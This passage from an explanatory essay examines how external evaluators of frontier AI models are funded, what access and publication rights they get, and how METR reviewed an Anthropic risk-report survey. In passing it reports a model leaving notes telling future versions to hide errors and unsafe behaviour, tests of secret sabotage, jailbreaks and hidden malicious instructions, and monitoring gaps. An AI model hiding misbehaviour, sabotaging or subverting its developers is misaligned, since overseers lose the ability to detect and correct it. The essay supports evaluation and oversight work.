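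Assigning evaluators at random could still work in a small field. Even with only two qualified groups, neither could win work by pleasing the developer, as long as the developer had no veto. Having so few groups would be a bigger problem for deterrence. A regulator with 40 audit firms can bar one for bad work, but a regulator with two would lose half its capacity by doing so, and both groups would have less fear of being barred because they would know this.

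The repeat measurements would work well for some tests. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the hacking tasks on the same version of the model, much as the technicians in Gujarat sampled the same outlets with the same methods. But when an expert judges how much a model would help someone make a weapon, no measurement can establish the right answer, so nobody could pay the expert for accuracy. A second expert could still score the same transcripts without seeing the first one's scores.

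The law also required Gujarat's plants to submit to audits. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which is presumably why honest reports led to less pollution. An honest report on an AI model has less effect if the developer can ignore it.

### Who pays for AI evaluations now

METR avoids the most obvious conflict by accepting no payment from AI companies. It relies on donations, and its rules now bar gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier appeal for funds, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said it was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

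One of the incentives she named remains, because the companies give METR free access to models and many free tokens, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could raise METR's costs by withdrawing the tokens, or stop some of its work by withdrawing early access.

Money has become less of a constraint for METR, which reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. With this many sources of income, METR can probably risk offending any one of them. The money also helps it recruit, since, as Barnes explained, it competes with AI companies for staff. But METR can't use the money to buy access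 to unreleased models.

An evaluator's donors can also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows them to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Even if an evaluator discloses its donations, readers may not learn whether its donors hold such stakes. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more, shows that Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but not what Coefficient Giving owns. The foundation has given Epoch more than $34 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

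Commercial evaluators face a different problem, because the companies they rate are also their most likely customers. Gray Swan, a security start-up, publishes ratings of AI models and says it pays for them itself and keeps editorial control. It has developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. One Nvidia model came last in a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance that at least one attack would succeed. That is mild evidence that the ratings are independent, though readers can't know whether a firm without the partnership would have tested something else.

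The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar a company from embedding an evaluator with which it has other significant business. The letter also rules out ownership by AI companies and payment that depends on the findings. It does not prohibit flat fees, and a ban on them would probably exclude every group without donors like METR's.

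### How relationships shaped a METR report

METR has published an unusually frank account of these pressures. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report METR wrote. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

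METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that it depends on strong working relationships with the companies and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR objected to a company's redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

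The most serious of these concessions is probably that a company could read a damning private report and withdraw without the public ever knowing it had taken part. METR may have had little choice, because some companies might have refused to join without that option. But readers can't treat the four participants as a fair sample of the industry, since companies with the most to hide had the most reason to withdraw.

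Leaving out weak claims is normally good editing, but it creates bias if the writer holds criticism to a stricter standard than praise. METR didn't say whether it had also cut flattering claims that were equally weak. A second editor with no ties to the companies could have reviewed both the critical and the flattering claims without knowing which company each one concerned. The reluctance to compare companies also has a drawback, because a ranking would put pressure on the worst performer.

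Most groups that rely on voluntary access probably make similar compromises, so this account shouldn't make METR look less trustworthy than evaluators that have published nothing like it. METR's admission is more believable because it goes against METR's own interest.

### When rivals test each other's models

A competitor has the expertise to test a rival's model and no wish to make it look good. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models, and published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards to make the tests possible.

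*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which covered four OpenAI models. The researchers found that the o3 reasoning model was as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the best of those tested at obeying a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them, but weaker than o3 at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented answers.

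OpenAI and Anthropic each reported some results that favoured the other. OpenAI noted that in one jailbreak test Claude performed about as well as o3 after allowing for mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI could have left out those mistakes if it only wanted to embarrass its rival. These favourable findings deserve more weight than the same praise in either company's report on its own models.

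The comparisons are less reliable because each company used testing tools it had built for itself. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with a text-only setup designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. In a test of secret sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own infrastructure, which didn't preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one step to the next. A rival that fails to draw out a model's full abilities can thus make the model look safer than it is, even though the rival would benefit from making it look less safe.

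The choice of scenarios may also have favoured the other company's models. Anthropic wrote some of its scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind, and OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that had worked against OpenAI's models. The competitor's models may have had different weaknesses. Anthropic also used a Claude model to score the conversations. It hid the tested model's name from the judge, but the scores could still have been biased towards answers that resemble Claude's own.

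Little depended on the results, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before it published criticism of the older ones. The companies also exchanged results before publication, which was a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings. But even without an agreement, two companies that hold unflattering findings about each other have a reason to soften their criticism, especially if they expect to repeat the exercise.

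Rivals can also cut off each other's access. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025, after the joint tests but before their publication, for breaking its terms of service. OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool while testing GPT-5, and OpenAI said it used the access for standard benchmarking and safety work. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. A contract would make access more dependable, but the reported terms covered only models already on the market, so the tests would come too late to inform the decision to release them. Anthropic expected joint tests to remain a small part of its safety testing, partly because they take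 so much organising.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and evaluators can adopt it without anyone's permission. It should cover job offers, past employment and free computing as well as grants. But disclosure leaves the incentive in place, and readers still can't work out how much to discount the findings. METR's readers know that it dropped some unflattering claims, but not how many or about whom. Disclosure is more useful when someone can act on it, for example by replacing a lead tester who is discussing a job with the developer.

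Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest. Evaluators would also have to switch companies after a set period. Gujarat's corrupt old audit system already had a rotation rule, so rotation would do little without a change in who chooses and pays the evaluators.

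The Gujarat experiment gives only limited support for a pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves and didn't test a pool that depends on the firms under audit. If contributions to an AI fund were voluntary, companies could threaten to leave after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. A compulsory levy would be safer, and the founding members shouldn't choose the fund's directors.

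Random assignment addresses the conflicts of interest that arise when developers choose their evaluators and evaluators want repeat work. The main objection is that a draw might send a cybersecurity group to test biology, or a group without the right security arrangements to handle an unreleased model. A fund could avoid this by keeping a list of qualified groups for each subject and drawing from it. Where a list has only one name, the fund could let that group do the main test and draw a second group at random from neighbouring fields to rerun part of it. Developers would probably object to working with strangers at short notice, and with some reason, since a tester who knows the company's systems needs less time to get started.

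Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees and can run tests that rely on classified knowledge, but they have conflicts of interest too. A government may want its own AI companies to beat foreign ones. CNBC reported that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to slow the industry. Officials may also hope for a better-paid job at a company they test. Gujarat's experience is discouraging here too, because the state's High Court brought in private auditors in 1996 to make up for the perceived failure of government inspections.

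A government, unlike a private evaluator, could pass a law requiring developers to grant access and preventing them from choosing their own evaluators. Without such a law, government testers need the developer's goodwill as much as METR does, and may be just as reluctant to lose it.

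## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Even an independent evaluator can't judge what it hasn't seen, and its findings don't help readers if it has agreed to keep them secret. In METR's early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, everything was under a non-disclosure agreement. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. By the autumn of 2026, some evaluators had desks inside the companies and could publish without permission, while others worked under much tighter terms. A statement that outside evaluators found no problem can therefore mean very different things, depending on what they were allowed to see and publish.

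### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose an outside group gives a model the 50 hacking tasks from the earlier example, and the model solves 6, below the limit of 10. How reassuring this result is depends on what else the group could see.

An outside evaluation that finds no dangerous capability isn't very reassuring if the evaluators used only the public product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of queries can leave too few attempts for a reliable figure. Such a test shows what an ordinary customer could get from the product at the time, but it can't support a claim that the model lacks the capability, and it comes too late to affect the release decision.

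With a version that doesn't refuse and has its filters switched off, the group can measure the model's ability separately from the effect of its safeguards. If that version solves 14 tasks, the model itself is over the limit, and the difference between 14 and the protected version's 6 roughly shows how much the safeguards hold back. The group needs to test both versions because it can't tell whether the safeguards work from the unprotected one alone.

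The model's written reasoning can help show whether it failed a task because a tool crashed, because it misunderstood the task, or because it decided not to try. Forty-four failures caused by a broken tool are not evidence about the model. But written reasoning can't prove that a model never intends to deceive anyone, because the reasoning may be incomplete.

Some evaluators also get log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. These are most useful for studying rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact reply directly. The calculation covers only wordings the evaluator thought of, and it is much less useful when the model reasons at length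 before answering, because a huge number of different chains of reasoning could lead to the same reply.

If evaluators are allowed to train the model further, they can test the stronger claim that a little training wouldn't bring out the ability. If a few days of training on hacking exercises raise the score from 6 to 25, anyone who stole the model could probably do the same. Access to the model's internals, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, makes the search for weaknesses more efficient because evaluators can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely instead of guessing. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks that used internals gave more robust results than questions alone. Even with this access, a failed search only shows that the methods evaluators tried didn't find a weakness.

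None of this shows how the model came to behave as it does. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who tested only the finished model might never have seen this. Training data and records can also show whether the model was trained on the 50 hacking tasks, or on very similar ones, and whether it was rewarded for cheating.

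Internal documents are the only way to check many claims about the company. They might show that the developer ran the same 50 tasks, got a score of 14 and left it out of the system card. They are also needed to check claims about monitoring. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model. Apollo adds that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about the break-in is supported by the fact that one of the models involved was a prototype OpenAI never planned to release.

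Private conversations with staff help evaluators learn which documents to ask for. For example, an engineer might mention that a hacking test had an earlier version with harder tasks. Without that conversation, evaluators might not know to look for the earlier version. They still need to check the claim against other sources, because the employee may be mistaken or spiteful.

### Two scales for access and assurance

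Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, based on how much access evaluators have to the model and how much information they get about it. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to deploy a model depends on the results. They treat time separately, and it also varies. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days.

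In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading an audit as a whole, based on how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company it examines. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more auditing.

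| Level | What the evaluator has | Claims it still can't test |
|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and minimal information | The model would stay harmless after further training. The company has reported all its results. |
| **AL2** | Some internals, such as log-probabilities, and substantial information | The model would stay harmless after further training. |
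| **AL3** | Full internals, further training and comprehensive information | The company follows its own safety policy. |
| **AAL-1** | The best of current practice in January 2026, with heavy reliance on what the company provides about a particular system | The company as a whole manages its risks well. |
| **AAL-2** | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the whole company | The company hasn't seriously deceived the auditor. |
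| **AAL-3** | A broader examination that takes fewer of the company's statements on trust; not yet feasible | The company hasn't seriously deceived the auditor. |
| **AAL-4** | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company; not yet feasible | No danger exists that nobody thought to look for. |

An evaluator can have full access to a model's internals but none to the company's records. Such an evaluator could do excellent work on whether the model can hack, but would have to take the company's word on whether anyone monitors the model. Nobody can yet carry out an audit that rules out serious deception, so even the best outside report available today depends partly on the developer's honesty.

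### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

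Anthropic announced its terms a week later. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators get less access, and Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides establish a working relationship.

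OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, each cover a particular question. Apollo's has the most publicly available detail. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with a good interface to the model could test only the second claim. Testing the others requires training records, logs of internal use and details of the monitoring system, and OpenAI has agreed to provide at least some of these.

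| Arrangement | Scope and announced length | Access | Publication | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, lowest tier** (SecureBio) | A narrow question, such as the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve the report, which gives it a veto. | CNA |
| **Anthropic, middle tier** | Broader than the lowest tier | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them in public. | CNA |
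| **Anthropic, top tier** (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices; six people | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, who can talk to the team freely | No veto. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it cut too much. | CNA, Clubic |
| **OpenAI and Apollo** | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Agreed models, code and training records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential material, though not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. | thezvi, UA.News |
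| **OpenAI and METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further study of monitoring not yet settled | Checkpoints, samples of training and test runs, and monitoring records | Published after OpenAI redacts confidential material | thezvi, Boise State Public Radio |
| **OpenAI and Transluce** | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results; researchers whom OpenAI has approved | As for METR, but with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI | thezvi |
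| **OpenAI and Goodfire** | Analysis of models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. | thezvi |

OpenAI's announcement also allows the company to request publication delays. A short delay gives engineers time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it, but a long one could hold a report back until it is too late to inform the release decision.

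METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, since the team can look across the company and check many statements itself. OpenAI's agreements are harder to classify. Evaluators may be able to investigate the chosen questions as deeply as any evaluator can at Anthropic, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. But thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is a large part of an AAL-2 audit's purpose.

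### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said the terms fell short of Sam Altman's "employee-like access" because none of the four groups can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the outside team.

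The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired that autumn all saw the terms as a retreat. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating over something Altman had already promised. The three researchers know the arrangements better than most critics, but they also have a dispute with the company.

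OpenAI pointed to the lack of agreed standards in its reply. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for the safety claims in question.

The critics are right that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An employee who couldn't use Slack and could discuss work only with approved colleagues wouldn't have employee-like access in any ordinary sense, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could offer much more. OpenAI's point about standards explains why terms differ between companies, but not why OpenAI didn't keep this promise. If METR finds misaligned behaviour in the training run, the restrictions won't weaken that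 finding. They matter more if METR finds nothing, because an employee who knew where to look may have been unable to tell METR.

The rule about official statements creates a similar imbalance. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and readers can later hold the company to any formal statement it makes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. But a worried employee can't speak to Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved the conversation, and the employees on the approved list probably aren't the ones with the most awkward things to say.

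### METR's proposal

CNA reported that on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. METR was negotiating with developers at the time, so the proposal was partly a bargaining position. The terms are still a useful checklist, because in their absence a developer could influence an outside report without changing the tests.

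METR also described what a thorough study of unreleased models would need. According to Mother Jones, it said evaluators should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulation tools, much as a staff member working on similar problems could. It wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and an analysis of incidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the study it had agreed to was "less expansive" than this.

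If a survey is narrow and the developer chooses the training run, it can choose one that it already believes to be clean. A broad survey would protect against this. OpenAI chose its largest run, which was a sensible choice and probably not the most flattering one, but another run might have behaved worse. The evaluator could also avoid the problem by picking the run itself, either at random from a complete list or after talking to staff.

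### Why the right to mention a redaction matters

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had cut, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

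If an evaluator can't say whether the company cut anything from its report, readers are worse informed even when nothing was cut. Suppose readers think there is a 10% risk that a model is unsafe. If it is unsafe, the company will remove something important from the report 60% of the time. If it is safe, the company will do so only 10% of the time, to protect a trade secret. Readers should then raise their estimate to 40% if the evaluator reports an important cut, and lower it to just under 5% if the evaluator reports that there was none. An honest company therefore gains from letting evaluators report redactions, because readers who see the same text in either case would otherwise have no reason to move from 10%.

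In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, rather than the companies', about whether the redactions matter.

Anthropic's top tier goes further by setting the categories of redaction in advance, much as a registered plan sets the pass mark. If the company could define what was confidential after reading the draft, it would be tempted to stretch the definition to cover bad news. OpenAI's promise to Apollo not to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable is weaker protection, because most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model contain something confidential and OpenAI can also cut the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers might then learn that Apollo is worried but be unable to tell whether the worry is justified.

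### The companies' reasons for limits

Developers have reasons to restrict access other than hiding bad news. Anthropic says that some of its information would help malicious people and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators, who often work with several competing companies, could pass on know-how without meaning to. Even modest access can reveal secrets. For example, researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design.

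The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR, which hardly matters for a hacking test. But it could matter a great deal for a claim that monitors can read a model's reasoning, because the architecture partly determines how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That is a reasonable compromise if METR is allowed to tell readers when Anthropic has refused.

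Withholding customer data is the easiest restriction to defend, because customers didn't agree to let outsiders read their conversations and most safety tests don't need them. But evaluators do need some real conversations to measure how often a company's filters miss dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, and Charnock and colleagues discuss tools that let outsiders run an analysis without seeing the data. These tools aren't yet convenient enough for routine use, and an AI summary may leave out important details.

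Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular access reviews and at least one security audit a year. Even so, a nonprofit that holds secrets from several leading AI companies is an attractive target and can't match their security budgets.

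Keeping confidential material on the developer's premises removes much of this risk. During the summer tests at OpenAI, staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that stayed on site. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of which files an auditor opened, and on-site rooms for reading documents. These measures take up staff time but don't limit what an evaluator can learn. Restricting which employees an evaluator can talk to does limit it, and adds much less security, because a team that can already read source code and training records is unlikely to learn anything more dangerous from talking to employees.

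The Indian Express reported two other ideas under discussion: having company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and barring those evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Observation makes sense when someone is handling secret code, but it would defeat the purpose of a private interview. A ban on working elsewhere would be reasonable for individuals but harmful if applied to whole organisations, because the field is small and both companies are using METR. Anthropic's agreement addresses this by separating the embedded team from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

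### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that even excellent access would be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people with employee-level access would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading.

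A small team of outside evaluators can learn about common failures without reading every session in which an AI agent works inside the company. If one in every 100 sessions contains serious misbehaviour that the monitors missed, a team that reads 300 sessions chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%, so the team can learn very little about rare failures unless it has a good way to narrow the search. These figures also assume that the evaluators draw the sample themselves and recognise misbehaviour when they see it. If the company picks the 300 sessions, the evaluators can conclude almost nothing about the rest.

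Random samples don't help evaluators judge whether managers overrule safety staff when a launch is at stake. For that, evaluators need to follow a few decisions closely, and six people could do so for perhaps a handful of launches a year. More people would help, but they are hard to find. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers even after raising a lot of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

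### When the outsiders' evidence is weak

Independence and good access don't guarantee good work. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in were open about the faults in theirs. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anyone with access can check a damning log entry found this way, but a finding that the logs contain nothing else of concern is less reliable because no human read most of them.

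Most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. An academic group that tests a chatbot through its ordinary interface, with a simple prompt and no tools, can underestimate a model as badly as a developer that doesn't want to find a problem. Outsiders can also overestimate danger. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with more time can rerun tests with surprising results and learn enough about the system to avoid false alarms.

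Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, make their procedures reproducible where they can, and let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. If a developer retrains a model after an outside test, even an excellent test is weak evidence about the version now on sale. Academic studies are especially likely to go out of date, because a paper can take months to write and publish while developers update their models every few weeks.

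## Outside reviews of developers' safety reports

An outsider can also leave the testing to the developer and check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. An external review costs less than a new evaluation and can cover claims that testing a finished model wouldn't settle, such as how the company trained it. But the reviewer works mostly from material the company supplies. METR has written several such reviews since 2025, most of them about Anthropic. The May 2026 review is a good first example because the main evidence was a survey of 16 people, and the survey's problems can be understood with little technical background.

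### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could advance weapons, or AI itself, faster than anyone could prepare for. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator of automation in other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

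Anthropic had tests for this ability, but its models already scored too high on most of them to rule it out. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

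Five of the 16 people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the Risk Report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer.

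The choice of answer options matters more than the one missing answer out of 16. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. Even if all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could have truthfully reported a unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

The follow-up could also only make the result more reassuring, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers were worrying. If two of the other eleven had ticked the reassuring box because they misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

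The wording may have influenced the answers too. Anthropic told respondents at the top of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the company's name for a level of capability that requires stricter safeguards. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The sample was also small, at 16 people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no dissenter among them if one in six of all its researchers disagreed with the conclusion.

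### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It changed its assessment because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic also sent extra material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

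METR also raised two objections unrelated to the survey. First, Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but a model could speed up AI progress enormously without doing so, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the research direction. Second, Anthropic hadn't explained why automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true but wanted to see an argument.

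METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty but doesn't threaten the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it probably does threaten it. It found several significant issues and no critical ones, but these grades depend partly on evidence from outside the report. METR explained that without that evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough. The lack of critical issues is therefore some reassurance about whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but METR's poor verdict on the report's own evidence is a better guide to whether Anthropic's procedure would have caught a dangerous model. The outside evidence that reassured METR included months of uneventful public use, which a company doesn't have when it decides whether to release its next model.

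### What a registered plan would have prevented

Some of these faults arose because Anthropic could make choices after seeing the answers, and a registered survey plan would have dealt with them. Others were in the design from the start.

| Fault | Effect of a registered plan | What the outsider contributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers.** | It would have prevented this by requiring the company to contact everybody or nobody, and to publish the answers from before and after. | METR read summaries of the messages and looked for signs of pressure. |
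| **Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no.** | It would have set a rule for missing answers, but readers couldn't have told whether Anthropic followed it. | METR learned of the missing answer through private correspondence. |
| **The survey asked about "modest" improvements, but the report left out that word.** | A public plan would have let any reader compare the wording. | METR had the survey questions. |
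| **Only 16 people took part.** | It would have fixed the number in advance, possibly at 16. | METR asked for a larger sample and more detail on how long people had used the model. |
| **The lowest option was "below 50%".** | Anthropic could have registered the same options. | METR pointed out that the answers couldn't support "very low". |
| **Employees may judge AI's effect on their work badly.** | None | METR had run randomised trials on this question. |
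| **The argument ignored research that is much faster but not fully automated.** | None | METR supplied the missing scenario. |

A good plan includes a rule for which results would lead to which conclusion, and writing that rule might have exposed the problem with the options. If Anthropic had been required to write beforehand that it would call the risk very low as long as everyone put the chance below 50%, somebody would probably have objected.

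A careful colleague could have spotted most of the remaining faults, and Anthropic did have an internal review of the report, which it shared with METR. But the public could learn about the missing answer only from someone with access to the company's private records and a reason to mention it. METR also had experience with randomised trials that few people inside Anthropic were likely to have.

### Limits of the May review

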